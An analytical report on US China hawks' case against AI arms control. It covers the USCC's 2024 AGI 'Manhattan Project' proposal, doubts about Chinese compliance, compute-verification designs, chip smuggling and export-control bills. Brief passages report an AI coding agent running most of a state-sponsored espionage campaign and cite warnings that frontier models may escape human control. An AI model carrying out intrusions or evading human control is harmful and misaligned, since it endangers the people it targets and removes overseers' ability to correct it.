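# US China hawks and the case against AI arms control with Beijing

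## What did the US-China Commission recommend in 2024, and on what grounds?

The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission is a bipartisan, twelve-member panel that advises Congress on how the economic relationship with China affects American security. In November 2024 the Commission urged Congress to fund a crash program to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defined as AI systems as good as or better than people across all cognitive domains.

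The proposal is part of a larger debate over how the United States should respond to a rival that is developing the same technology. One possible response is AI arms control, in which states agree to limits on building or using advanced AI, such as a cap on training runs (the long computations that produce a model) or a mutual pause. Many lawmakers, congressional advisers and security analysts reject arms control or doubt that it could work, often because they expect Beijing to break its word. People with this outlook are usually called China hawks. They come from both US parties, see China's government as a strategic adversary, and favor pressure over accommodation. They tend to prefer a lasting American lead, protected by export controls, which are legal limits on selling or supplying things abroad, in this case mainly AI chips and the tools for making them.

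### How the Commission works

Congress created the Commission in October 2000. In the ChinaTalk podcast interview *The China Commission's Report*, commissioner Michael Kuiken recalls that lawmakers were then debating China's entry into the World Trade Organization and permanent normal trade relations. They approved both, and wanted a body to monitor China and the executive branch. Congressional leaders pick the members. Senate Democratic leader Chuck Schumer appointed Kuiken, and House Speaker Mike Johnson appointed Leland Miller, the podcast's other guest.

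The Commission cannot make policy, but it advises Congress. Each year it holds about six hearings, each co-chaired by a Republican and a Democrat, and its staff produce a report of some 800 pages with recommendations. For USCC's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024), the commissioners heard 59 expert witnesses, received classified and unclassified briefings, and closed the text on October 11. All twelve voted to approve it. *Tightening Export Controls Among Recommendations of Annual China Report*, from the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, describes the Commission as having a "generally hardline stance" and typically calling for fairly aggressive action.

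### The Manhattan Project proposal

The 2024 report contains 32 recommendations. The commissioners singled out ten as the most important, the first of which is that Congress "establish and fund a Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and ..." AGI. The Manhattan Project was the American wartime effort that built the first atomic bombs.

The first of two specific measures is "broad multiyear contracting authority" for the executive branch, with funding, so that it can sign long deals with leading AI, cloud and data center companies. Long deals matter because Congress normally funds agencies a year at a time, and a company deciding whether to build a very large data center wants a customer who will still be there when it opens. Kuiken, who first put the idea to his fellow commissioners, explained in Axios' *U.S.-China commission pushes race to AGI* (2025) that the atomic bomb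 and the Apollo moon landings also relied on contracts with industry. His idea therefore looks more like a giant procurement program than a secret laboratory.

The other measure would have the secretary of defense give a "DX rating" to "items in the artificial intelligence ecosystem". Under the Defense Priorities and Allocations System, which rests on the Defense Production Act of 1950, the government can attach one of two ratings to an order. A supplier generally has to accept an order with the lower rating, DO, and fill it ahead of ordinary commercial work when the two conflict. An order with the DX rating goes ahead of both. If a factory has one large transformer ready, and an electric utility, a DO-rated military project and a DX-rated AI data center all need it by the same date, the data center gets it. A DX rating doesn't provide money or increase the supply of transformers, so other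 buyers have to wait longer, and these could include other defense programs. The commissioners did not specify which "items" they meant, but chips, memory, cooling equipment and power gear are all plausible.

The recommendation also has no budget figure or deadline, assigns the work to no particular agency, and contains no plan for keeping an AGI under control once it is built. The Commission gave two different targets in a single sentence, describing AGI as systems "as good as or better than" humans across all cognitive domains and then as systems that "would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task". The second comes close to what most people in the field call superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every area. A contractor could reach the first target years before the second, so a government funding the work would need to know which one it was paying for.

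### What the Commission wrote about negotiated limits

The recommendation does not mention treaties, though people often cite it as the hawks' alternative to arms control. In its AI section, USCC's *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024), the report's technology chapter, neither proposes negotiated limits on advanced AI nor argues against them. It also does not discuss whether a cap on training runs could work or how anyone would check compliance.

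In a one-page box on Chinese diplomacy, the Commission credited Beijing with "limited steps": China attended the UK's AI Safety Summit in November 2023, agreed that month to hold talks with the United States on AI risk, backed a nonbinding UN resolution in March 2024 and met American officials in Geneva that May. The Commission called this engagement "surface-level" and judged that China had shown little willingness to accept firm commitments on military AI. It cited a Chinese position paper of December 2021 that asked all countries not to use AI to seek "absolute military advantage" but made an exception for legitimate national defense, which the Commission thought might cover the forcible unification of Taiwan. It also noted that China had declined to support a US-led declaration on responsible military use of AI, and had given no public answer in May 2024 when an American official invited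 it to commit to human control of nuclear weapons.

That last item was soon out of date. On November 16, 2024, five weeks after the text closed and three days before its release, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed in Lima that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The statement was narrow and nonbinding, so it does little to weaken the Commission's general judgment. But that judgment concerned military uses of AI. The box does not address whether Beijing would accept or honor a limit on building AGI, so doubts about Chinese compliance with such a limit have to rest on other evidence.

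### The case for going first

The commissioners argued that whichever country leads in key technologies, particularly those that reward the first mover, will shift the balance of power in its favor and benefit economically far into the century. Jacob Helberg, a commissioner who was also a senior adviser to the chief executive of the software company Palantir, cited history, telling Reuters that countries that are first to exploit periods of rapid technological change can often shift the global balance of power.

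That generalization seems right, and "can often" leaves room for exceptions. Whether it supports a race depends on how long the first mover's advantage lasts. The Manhattan Project is an awkward precedent, because the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949, four years after the United States, and China followed in 1964. If AGI behaves like the bomb, the winner of the race leads for a few years and then faces a standoff. In a stronger version of Helberg's argument, AGI speeds up the research that produces the next AGI, so a lead of months grows until nobody can close it. The case for a race depends heavily on whether that is true. The Commission did not argue for it in the AI section, and should have done so to justify such a large recommendation.

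Most of the rest of the AI section describes an American lead, which makes the urgency harder to explain. Citing outside estimates, the Commission put Chinese chipmakers about five years behind in high-volume production of leading-edge logic chips. Three American companies held 67 percent of the world cloud market, while the three largest Chinese companies held roughly 8 percent. The chairman of the Chinese technology giant Alibaba said the country's AI firms were at least two years behind their American peers.

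USCC also gave reasons to distrust that lead. Blacklisted Chinese companies were renting time on restricted Nvidia chips through cloud services, which export controls barely covered. Chinese developers were building on American open models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. China's share of the most elite AI researchers had risen from under 3 percent in 2019 to 12 percent in 2022. And military uses of AI probably need only a fraction of the computing power that the commercial market does, so a chip shortage might hold back Chinese companies long before the Chinese army. Several of these valid concerns are about China getting access to American technology. They support restricting that access at least as much as they support developing AGI faster, because American spending on AGI also helps China if it can rent the chips and copy the models.

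### Is China racing to AGI?

Helberg told Reuters that China "is racing towards AGI". The journalist Garrison Lovely searched the Commission's 793-page report for evidence of this and found very little. Lovely found only a handful of mentions of AGI, all in passages recommending that the United States build it.

The AI section supports this. It describes a 2017 plan to make China a leader in AI theory, technology and applications by 2030, and an "AI+" initiative to work digital technology into the real economy. It counts about 50 Chinese companies developing AI models and covers chips, data centers and military procurement in detail. All of this shows a government that badly wants AI. The closest the chapter comes to evidence of a crash program is its account of Project 596, the national effort that produced China's atomic bomb, and later state research drives modeled on the same idea. That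 history shows that Beijing could run a Manhattan Project, but not that it had one under way for AGI in 2024.

Lovely compared the claim to the "missile gap" of the late 1950s, when American officials and politicians warned of a Soviet lead in long-range missiles that turned out not to exist. Lovely also listed technical slips in the text, such as a reference to "ChatGPT-3", which never existed, and a description of the company OpenAI as "a closed model". The slips are embarrassing in a document whose top recommendation concerns AI, but they have little bearing on whether the recommendation is sound, and the missing evidence matters much more.

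The commissioners received classified briefings and put some of what they learned in a classified annex, so they may have had evidence of a race that the public text leaves out. But Kuiken's own account suggests otherwise. He told Axios in February 2025 that he had advised his colleagues to assume China's progress could surprise them at any time, and not to wait for the intelligence community to announce that China was further ahead than anyone thought. That is an argument for acting without evidence of a race, on the reasoning that the loss would be so large that waiting for proof is the greater risk.

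The Commission's case gained some support in January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model good enough to unsettle American assumptions about the gap between US and Chinese AI. Randall Schriver, then the Commission's vice chair, called the timing "really quite helpful" as the new administration looked at tightening export controls. The model showed that China was closer than the 2024 text implied. It was weaker evidence about what the Chinese state was trying to build, since a private company can be good at AI, or even pursue AGI, without a national program behind it.

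The insurance argument is also flawed because buying fire insurance doesn't make a fire more likely, whereas an openly declared American race might well persuade Beijing to begin the program the Americans feared. Anyone who relies on Kuiken's reasoning has to believe that this is unlikely or that China would begin the program anyway.

Kyle Chan, who studies Chinese technology policy, testified in April 2026 that China is running several AI races rather than a single one. One of those could be a race to AGI, but his point makes AGI a poor summary of what Beijing is after. The Commission's own working-group paper, *Two Loops* (2026), repeats the 2024 definition of AGI and then explains that China's term "general AI" centers on goals such as manufacturing productivity, while the American term centers on rivaling human cognition. That is hard to reconcile with Helberg's flat statement to Reuters.

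### Would rivals sit still?

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, raised a different objection in *Superintelligence Strategy* in March 2025. They granted that AGI would be decisive but asked what China would do while the United States was building it. The three are unlikely advocates of going easy on Beijing, and their paper supports tight controls on AI chips and a strong domestic chip industry.

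Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that Beijing would have a strong motive to act early if it believed an American program was close to a system that would give Washington lasting dominance. If the program succeeded, China would be permanently subordinate, and if the program built the system but failed to control it, China would share in the disaster. Waiting would therefore be Beijing's worst option. Beijing also has the means to act: spies, cyberattacks that corrupt a training run, attacks on the power supply and, at the extreme, missiles aimed at data centers, which are huge and hard to hide. The three call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with nuclear deterrence. They argue that a Manhattan Project for AGI assumes rivals will accept being beaten.

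The strength of this objection depends on details that nobody knows well. Sabotage has to come at the right moment, and an outsider may not be able to tell when a rival's research is nearing the threshold. An attack on American soil would risk a war. Private companies are also already building the data centers, so the targets exist whether or not Congress funds anything. But a national program with "racing" in its charter would remove any doubt about intent, which a would-be saboteur is trying to judge. The objection therefore applies most strongly to the Commission's public aim of reaching AGI first, which sets its proposal apart from ordinary industrial policy.

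Kuiken and Schriver gave their interview a month before the paper came out, so they were not responding to it. When Axios asked about the risk of humans losing control of AGI, Kuiken said he would take American democracy over the Chinese government "any day of the week", but acknowledged "definitely risks along the way" that would need confronting. Schriver was more worried about being "asleep at the switch" while China surged ahead. Both men addressed who should control the technology, but not whether anyone could control it or what a frightened rival might do in the meantime.

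### What came of it

Congress did not act quickly. In February 2025 it was busy with reconciliation, the fast-track budget procedure, and the commissioners were still presenting their report to lawmakers and officials. In the later ChinaTalk interview, the host asked the two commissioners to make the case for Congress's influence on China policy. Kuiken mentioned the BIOSECURE Act, a biotechnology bill that began as a Commission idea and had not yet passed. He also pointed to the screening of American investment abroad, but did not mention the AGI program, which he had proposed himself.

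By then the Commission's top recommendation had changed. Its 2025 report made 28 recommendations, and the top one, according to The Tribune's *US-China Commission flags 10 urgent recommendations for US Congress*, was to create a single federal body for economic statecraft. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, this body would absorb the Commerce Department's export-control bureau and the Treasury office that runs sanctions, among other offices, in response to China's "systematic and persistent evasion" of export controls and sanctions. Miller argued for it on the grounds that the commerce secretary's main job is to promote American business abroad, so an official one level down who wants to block a profitable sale has to oppose the boss.

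Breaking Defense's *Congress should establish, fund new quantum tech initiative to beat China* (2025) reports that the Commission again wanted a sweeping technology initiative, this time to keep the United States ahead in quantum technology and AI. As in 2024, the Commission argued for getting there first, now on the ground that whoever leads in these technologies will control the encryption of the digital economy.

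The Commission published its next report on November 18, 2026. Schriver now chairs the Commission and Kuiken is vice chair; both publicly defended the AGI program it proposed. The AI chapter in USCC's *2026 Annual Report to Congress* (2026), "Silicon to Sovereignty," covers China's bid to control the whole chain of AI production, from chip wafers to trained model weights.

Radio Free Asia's *美国会对华年度报告出炉* (2026), a Chinese-language news summary, reports 30 recommendations and describes two on AI that are far more specific than anything in the 2024 proposal. One concerns Chinese open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Such a model would need an independent security assessment and a time-limited authorization before an American organization could use it in critical infrastructure, in national security work or with sensitive personal data. The Commission also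 wants fuller disclosure of where models come from.

The other recommendation would amend the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. A company that wants to export advanced AI chips to China would have to certify that the sale does not crowd out manufacturing and AI capacity that the United States needs, including advanced wafers, high-bandwidth memory and the packaging that joins chips together. The certification would not cover how the Chinese buyer would use the chips. Radio Free Asia's summary mentions no AGI program, but it covers only some of the 30 recommendations.

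## Why do they expect Beijing to break an AI agreement?

The Commission barely discussed whether China would keep an agreement on advanced AI. *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake* (Dodge and Hochberg, 2026) makes the fullest argument that China wouldn't. The National Institute for Public Policy, a Virginia think tank, published the essay in July. Michaela Dodge is a research scholar there, and Michael Hochberg is a physicist who has founded several semiconductor companies.

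The hawks make four main claims. American courts would enforce a treaty at home, while the Chinese Communist Party would make sure nobody in China obeyed it. China is behind in AI, so slowing everyone down helps it. Inspectors cannot count AI the way they counted missiles. And arms control with hostile governments has failed before. Someone could accept any one of these claims and still want a treaty.

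### Enforcement at home

Suppose the United States and China agreed to cap training runs. An American lab that went over the cap would face regulators and courts, and its lawyers would tell it to stop. In China, the Communist Party controls the courts and could order a lab to keep training past the cap. Dodge and Hochberg conclude that the treaty would bind only the United States, and that Beijing favors AI arms control partly for this reason.

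The legal systems do differ, but American negotiators faced the same contrast with the Soviet Union. They relied on satellites, later on inspectors, and on the option of leaving the treaty, rather than on Soviet judges. The argument about courts is a good reason to refuse an agreement that rests on promises alone, but a much weaker reason to refuse one with strong verification, the means by which each party checks that the other is complying.

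Dodge and Hochberg's only evidence of how China treats its commitments comes from trade deals, in which they think Beijing took the benefits and used state power to block enforcement. Security pledges are more comparable to an AI agreement, and China's record on those is not reassuring. In September 2015, with Washington threatening sanctions, Xi Jinping and Barack Obama agreed that neither government would conduct or knowingly support the online theft of trade secrets for commercial gain. The security company FireEye saw fewer successful Chinese intrusions around that time, although the decline had begun in mid-2014. By late 2018 Rob Joyce, a senior official at the National Security Agency, was saying publicly that China had gone well beyond the bounds of the deal. In its arms control compliance reports, the State Department has also questioned for years whether China keeps to its moratorium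 on nuclear explosive tests and whether it fully ended an old biological weapons program.

None of those pledges gave outsiders a right to inspect, so they are decent evidence of how Beijing treats unmonitored promises but weaker evidence of how it would treat monitored ones.

### Smuggling, copying and spying

Hawks more often point to what Chinese companies and agencies are doing now. The main collection of cases is *Buy What It Can, Steal What It Must*, which the House Select Committee on China published on April 16, 2026. The committee, chaired by Republican Rep. John Moolenaar, focuses on strategic competition with the Chinese Communist Party.

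According to the House Select Committee on China, the Chinese design firm Sophgo ordered nearly three million chip components from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC as if they were its own products, then diverted them to Huawei. Huawei had been under a strict US export ban since 2020. In another case, warehouse workers relabeled Nvidia chips with the invented brand name "SANDKYAN" and declared them as "adapters".

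The committee also covers distillation, or training one model on the outputs of another to copy some of its abilities. The American developer Anthropic traced more than 16 million exchanges with its models, made through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, to three Chinese companies. One of them, MiniMax, accounted for over 13 million, according to *China's Illicit Campaign to Steal and Subvert American AI Technology* (Mahmood, 2026). Yusuf Mahmood of the America First Policy Institute gave this testimony to the committee on the day it published its report.

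Dodge and Hochberg also cite an espionage case. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its coding agent, Claude Code, against about thirty targets in technology, finance, chemical manufacturing and government. The agent carried out 80 to 90 percent of the campaign by itself, and about four intrusions succeeded. Less than four months before the disclosure, China's premier had proposed a new world organization for AI cooperation.

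Much of this conduct is deceptive, but very little of it breaks a promise by China. China never agreed to American export controls and openly condemns them. A company that copies a model breaks the developer's terms of service, and most large governments spy, including the American one. The House Select Committee on China acknowledges that it uses "steal" in a "broader strategic sense" that includes some conduct existing law does not clearly cover. Not all of the accused are Chinese agents, either. In the biggest smuggling case, prosecutors charged a co-founder of Super Micro, an American server maker.

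The cases are still relevant to a treaty because they show that networks capable of stocking a secret data center already exist and that Beijing has not shut them down. An agreement would require the Chinese government to police its own companies, and the committee's report contains no sign that it has done so before.

The committee's most relevant evidence is that American officials who want to check where a chipmaking tool has ended up in China need permission in advance, can wait weeks or months for it, and then make the visit under escort by Chinese security personnel. An AI agreement with the same inspection terms would be close to worthless, so anyone seriously proposing one has to explain how inspectors would get better terms.

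### Does slowing down help whoever is behind?

Dodge and Hochberg write that "slowing everyone else down, while China tries to speed up, is its net advantage." The phrase "while China tries to speed up" assumes that China cheats. If both countries really stopped, the United States would keep its lead, which Mahmood estimated in April at about seven months. So this claim mostly depends on the previous one about enforcement.

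Hawks could make a stronger version of this argument that doesn't assume China would cheat. A cap on training runs would still let a country below the cap advance until it reached it. If American labs stopped at the level they had already reached, Chinese labs could legally catch up, perhaps within a year. An American who thinks the US lead keeps the peace would be right to see that as a drawback. The drawback is smaller for someone who thinks both countries are heading toward systems neither can control.

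Mahmood argues that distillation, which lets Chinese developers copy abilities from American models, may explain why Chinese models stay a steady few months behind, since independent research would be unlikely to produce such a regular gap. If that's right, an American pause would slow China as well, because there would be fewer new abilities to copy. China could still advance alone, but it would be doing the slow and expensive part of the research for the first time.

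Beijing is also probably not eager for everyone to slow down. According to Thorbecke's Bloomberg column *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (2026), it dismissed some of that year's AI warnings as "fearmongering" and saw the calls to slow development as an attempt to hold China back. If Beijing had expected to gain from a general slowdown, by cheating or otherwise, it would probably have welcomed those calls.

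### Can inspectors count AI?

Missiles are large and have one purpose, but Dodge and Hochberg point out that AI is a general-purpose technology. One model can write a legal brief in the morning and a phishing campaign at noon "with no inspectable change in inventory." States compete over computing time, model weights (the trained numbers that make up a model), engineers and electricity, and Dodge and Hochberg write that none of these can be inspected or capped.

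This argument appears in the part of the essay on the current state of AI. According to a closing note, Claude 4.7, an Anthropic model, wrote most of that part, and the ideas in it came from one author's conversation with the model. That doesn't make the argument wrong, and the authors repeat the conclusion elsewhere in the essay. But the paragraph on inspection cites no source, so the essay's main technical claim has little support.

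The claim is partly right. Nobody can look at a model's weights and tell whether its owner will use it for law or for crime, so a treaty that banned particular uses of AI would be very hard to check. A limit on training would be easier to check, because training a frontier model takes a lot of compute, the processing power used to train and run models. Inspectors could look for the physical signs of it, which are a great many specialized chips in one or a few places and the electricity supply to run them.

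If chips were impossible to track, the controls hawks favor would fail along with the treaty. Dodge and Hochberg want strict controls on hardware, cloud access and even "the chips already in the wild", and the Select Committee wants Congress to require security features that reveal when an exported chip has been diverted.

Hawks can reasonably reply that a leaky export control still does some good, since every chip it stops is one that China lacks, while a leaky treaty may do harm, because the honest party holds back and the cheat doesn't. A treaty should therefore have to meet a higher standard of proof. But this reply is about how much leakage is tolerable, and it gives up the claim that nobody can inspect anything.

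### What the technical proposals can detect

Researchers have published several designs for checking compliance with limits on compute. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) describes the basic scheme. The parties agree on a compute threshold, the amount of processing power above which a violation becomes possible, and then have to account for all compute above it. The analysis covers specialized AI chips but not consumer graphics cards. It considers only technical feasibility and leaves out questions of sovereignty, where the trouble over escorted visits would arise.

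*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) deals with data centers that a country has declared. Suppose China declares one and lists the work it will do there. A gateway device on the cables records a timestamp and a hash for every piece of traffic in and out. A hash is a short code computed from data. It changes if the data changes, and nobody can practically recover the data from it. Later the Americans pick a period, and the Chinese operator has to show that the declared work matches the recorded traffic. If it does, the Americans can be satisfied that the cluster was not also doing undeclared work.

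The device stores codes rather than the model itself, which partly answers Dodge and Hochberg's objection that proprietary models make verification impossible. But the device is still a schematic design, and it does not help with undeclared data centers.

Undeclared sites are the main difficulty in verifying an agreement. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) acknowledges that checks on monitored chips cannot rule out research or training in secret data centers. A violator could also test forbidden ideas on a small secret cluster and then use them in a large training run at a monitored one.

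*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) proposes finding hidden sites through satellite and infrared images, inspections of suspect places, whistleblowers, and the records of companies that supply cooling and other specialized parts. Images and inspections would work poorly against a well-guarded site that is underwater or otherwise concealed. Whistleblowers and records of who has held each chip could still work if a cheater split the chips among many small sites. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection as currently deployable, but visits take a lot of labor and cannot provide continuous monitoring.

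Together, these methods would probably make a very large secret program risky but leave a small one possible. Whether that is good enough depends on how much a small program could achieve, which keeps increasing as algorithms improve.

### The $2.5 billion smuggling case, in chips

In March 2026, prosecutors indicted Super Micro's co-founder and two associates for allegedly diverting $2.5 billion in Nvidia-powered servers to China, using dummy servers and forged documents to fool auditors. Moolenaar said it would be the largest export control violation in American history, according to the Washington Examiner's *The US-China AI war heats up* (2026).

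The House Select Committee on China says defendants in another case that month tried to order 750 servers for $170 million, or about $227,000 each. At that price, $2.5 billion would buy roughly 11,000 servers. The committee doesn't give the number of chips per server, but eight is standard for machines of this kind, which would make about 88,000 chips.

A second comparison gives a lower estimate of the number of chips in the smuggling case. The Chinese company ByteDance was reportedly using about 36,000 of Nvidia's newer B200 chips in Malaysia, in a build-out worth more than $2.5 billion. That price probably covers more than servers, and B200s are more expensive, so 36,000 is likely too low for the smuggling case. A fair guess is between 36,000 and 88,000 chips.

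Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model in 2024 on up to 16,000 Nvidia H100 chips. The alleged haul would have been enough for several runs of that size at once. It is small compared with the biggest American clusters of late 2026, which hold several hundred thousand chips, but it would have to count as a major violation under a treaty with a low threshold.

American investigators uncovered this case. Hawks can fairly reply that the servers had already gone, and that nobody knows how many other shipments got through. But if a buyer ran all these servers at one site, the site would be hard to hide from a satellite that can detect heat. An eight-chip server draws around 10 kilowatts, so 11,000 of them need about 110 megawatts before any cooling. American officials seem to have located a far smaller number of chips. In February 2026 a senior official told Reuters that restricted Nvidia chips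 belonging to DeepSeek were probably at its data center in Inner Mongolia. An earlier press report put the number of chips at several thousand.

Investigators could follow an American paper trail here because the servers came from an American company. That advantage may not last, since chips that China makes for itself would leave no such trail. US officials estimated that Huawei could make no more than about 200,000 advanced AI chips in 2025, so foreign supply still matters a great deal for now. Dodge and Hochberg cite estimates that the West's control over key inputs has a half-life of five to ten years. They offer this as a reason to use export controls while they work, but it is equally a reason to negotiate early, because the supply records that would help inspectors lose their value as that control declines.

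### Versailles, Moscow and Colin Gray

The essay's historical section begins with Germany, which rearmed in violation of the 1919 Treaty of Versailles. Dodge and Hochberg note that the other parties knew about the violations but lacked the political will to respond. That is a serious warning about how countries respond to violations, not about whether inspection is possible. An AI treaty might fare better on this point, because American labs that had paused would still have their chips and could resume training quickly, whereas the democracies of the 1930s needed years to rearm.

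The Soviet Union signed the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention and then ran an enormous secret germ-weapons program. The United States had given up its own offensive program. This fits another point in the essay, which is that a country that complies with a ban also stops learning about the technology, so it may not understand what the cheat has built. The same could happen with AI, because a country that had stopped training larger models would have to guess what a rival's larger model can do.

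But the convention had no inspections. Under the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, which did, the two countries destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles by 1991, with inspectors living beside each other's missile plants. Russia later developed a missile that the treaty banned, but tested and deployed it after the inspections had ended in 2001. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) includes draft terms for the United States and China that take wording from an earlier arms control treaty, the 1972 treaty on missile defenses, in which each side agreed not to interfere with the other's satellites and other remote monitoring.

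Dodge and Hochberg also bring up Atoms for Peace, the program President Eisenhower proposed in 1953 to share civilian nuclear technology, some of which ended up in weapons programs. That history is a good argument against sharing AI technology with rivals in exchange for promises, but countries could agree to cap training runs without sharing any technology.

The examples draw on an argument by the strategist Colin Gray, who held in *House of Cards* that meaningful arms control between real adversaries is politically impossible. In his view, countries that can agree on limits hardly need them, and countries that need limits can't agree. This explains a lot of failed diplomacy, but it treats hostility as all or nothing. Washington and Moscow were enemies in 1972 and still limited missile defenses for thirty years, because each thought an unlimited contest would leave it worse off. Such an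 agreement survives as long as both sides keep thinking so, so the argument again depends on what Beijing wants.

### Influence or fear?

Many hawks see China's AI diplomacy as a bid for influence. In *China's AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership*, Wong and Fedasiuk (2026) describe a series of Chinese initiatives since 2023 that present Beijing as a provider of public goods to developing countries. They argue that if Chinese standards spread, Chinese companies will find it easier to export their models and American companies will face higher costs. They concede that the diplomacy may be "more performative than substantive" but think it could succeed anyway.

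Dodge and Hochberg take a similar view and call multilateral AI frameworks "an attack vector". But suspicion of China's motives doesn't by itself settle whether to negotiate. Wong and Fedasiuk reach a sharply different conclusion and want the United States to join these forums and shape the rules. They argue that staying away would let Beijing shape them instead.

There is also evidence of real worry in Beijing. In November 2026 *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published Qing Yuan's *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* (2026), an essay on the practical challenges of governing AI worldwide. It warns that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, that AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations during an "intelligence explosion", and that the result might threaten human survival. It adds that no single country can manage such risks. *Trump on superintelligence*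 (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet.

According to Thorbecke, an official Chinese safety framework warns that AI may show a self-accelerating trend. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) judged that the experts behind China's AI safety association appeared genuinely concerned about catastrophic risks and might be influencing the leadership.

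Hawks can also find plenty of support in the *Qiushi* essay. It condemns unilateral export controls, defends each country's right to choose how it governs AI, and proposes starting with "low-sensitivity" subjects such as climate warnings and disaster relief. A government can sincerely fear a technology and still want to own it, and although the essay calls for safety red lines and human control of AI, it doesn't call for a cap on training or a pause, or offer to allow any inspections.

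The best reason to think Beijing might keep a narrow agreement is that China could lose little by doing so. If Chan is right that AGI is not Chinese policymakers' goal, Beijing would be giving up something it doesn't much want by accepting a limit that applied only to the very largest training runs and didn't affect AI use in factories and hospitals. Beijing's priorities could change quickly if AGI began to look close, and the agreement would have to hold at that point.

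## What do they want instead of negotiated limits?

The hawks want the United States and its allies to slow China down by refusing to sell it advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. Chinese developers would then have less compute, so they would train fewer large models and run fewer experiments, and American developers would stay ahead. Unlike negotiated limits, this plan wouldn't require the United States to trust Chinese promises or inspect Chinese data centers.

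The plan works only if chips are a chokepoint, an input that few suppliers can make, so that whoever controls it can deny it to others.

### The case for a lead

In June 2026 testimony to the U.S. Senate Committee on Banking, Housing, and Urban Affairs, David Feith, a former National Security Council official now at the Hudson Institute, granted that China has world-class engineers, enormous energy resources and a government able to mobilize both (Feith 2026). He still expected compute to decide the AI contest between China and the United States. Nvidia's leading chips are five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's best, and the gap could reach 17 times by 2027. Quantity is a bigger problem for China. Feith cited estimates that American companies would produce the equivalent of 6.89 million of Nvidia's B300 chips in 2026, and Huawei between 62,000 and 160,000, or about 1 to 2 percent as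 much.

Dmitri Alperovitch, who chairs the think tank Silverado Policy Accelerator, had told the House Select Committee much the same in April. According to *China's AI Chip Smuggling Threat Alarms US Lawmakers in Security Hearing*, he said "it all comes down to compute", and that talent, data and cash are not the binding constraint. Bloomberg Law's *Congress Urged to Pass Stricter AI Export Controls Against China* (2026) quotes him calling chip sales to China "the modern equivalent of selling rockets to the Soviets". The comparison is less reassuring than it sounds, because the Soviets put the first satellite and the first person into orbit without American rockets, although they lost the race to the moon.

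Dodge and Hochberg cite independent estimates that give the chokepoint a half-life of five to ten years. They think the longer end is achievable with strict controls, but that without them "the timeline collapses". Taken literally, a ten-year half-life leaves half the leverage in 2036 and a quarter in 2046. Yet Rep. Brian Mast, who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, and Sen. Jim Banks of Indiana described an "indefinite race" at a June event, according to the Office of Senator Jim Banks' *U.S. In 'Indefinite' AI Race With China, Congressmen Say* (2026). A shrinking advantage is an odd basis for an indefinite race. The plan makes more sense if the early leader pulls permanently ahead, an unproven assumption that also underlies the Commission's AGI program.

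Dodge and Hochberg also call the policy "unilateral", but it is only partly so. Companies in the United States account for 41 percent of the value added in chipmaking equipment, and those in Europe and Japan for 24 percent each, according to American Action Forum's *Beyond Chips*. Washington therefore has to persuade or pressure the Netherlands and Japan to cooperate. Beijing can also bargain over the restrictions, even though the hawks' plan doesn't rely on its agreement. In 2025 the Commerce Department extended its restrictions to companies at least half owned by a blacklisted firm, but Feith testified that the administration shelved the rule after Beijing threatened retaliation.

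### The bills and the Commerce rule

Supporters have tried to attach their bills to the defense authorization bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. The last lawmaker whose approval they needed was Sen. Tim Scott, the Republican chair of the Banking Committee, who changed his position and agreed on December 3 (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026), which draws partly on Bloomberg's reporting, describes three bills in the package. On December 5 the final text was not yet public, and both chambers still had to vote on it.

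| Measure | What it would do | Position on December 5, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI OVERWATCH Act (Mast, Banks) | Bar sales of the most advanced chips to China for at least 18 months and give Congress 30 days to block licenses for lesser ones | Cleared House Foreign Affairs 42 to 2 in January; due to go into the defense bill |
| Chip Security Act (Sen. Tom Cotton) | Require a way to detect diverted chips | House version cleared committee 42 to 0 in March; due to go in |
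| MATCH Act (Sen. Pete Ricketts) | Press allies to restrict chipmaking equipment, or apply US controls to their companies | Due to go in, with softer rules on servicing |
| GAIN AI Act (Banks) | Give American buyers first refusal on advanced chips | Passed the Senate in 2025 but fell out of that year's final defense bill; not among the three |
| Remote Access Security Act | Extend export controls to chips rented through the cloud | Passed the House; not among the three, though OVERWATCH now has remote-access language |
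| Commerce rule on remote access | Require licenses for advanced chips in overseas data centers that sell significant computing power to Chinese companies | In effect since November 19 |

The U.S. Senate's *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026), as Banks introduced it in April, sorts chips mainly by "total processing performance", which is roughly a chip's peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it handles. The bill sets thresholds at 4,800 and 21,000. Nvidia's H200 performs about 1,980 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, for a score near 15,800. That puts it between the thresholds, so a sale to China would need a license and notice to Congress. The B200, from the newer Blackwell generation, scores about 36,000 and falls in the restricted class. For any data center chip that first went on sale after January 1, 2026, the restricted class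 starts at 4,800. This would stop Nvidia from repeating what it did with the H20, which it designed to score just under an earlier limit.

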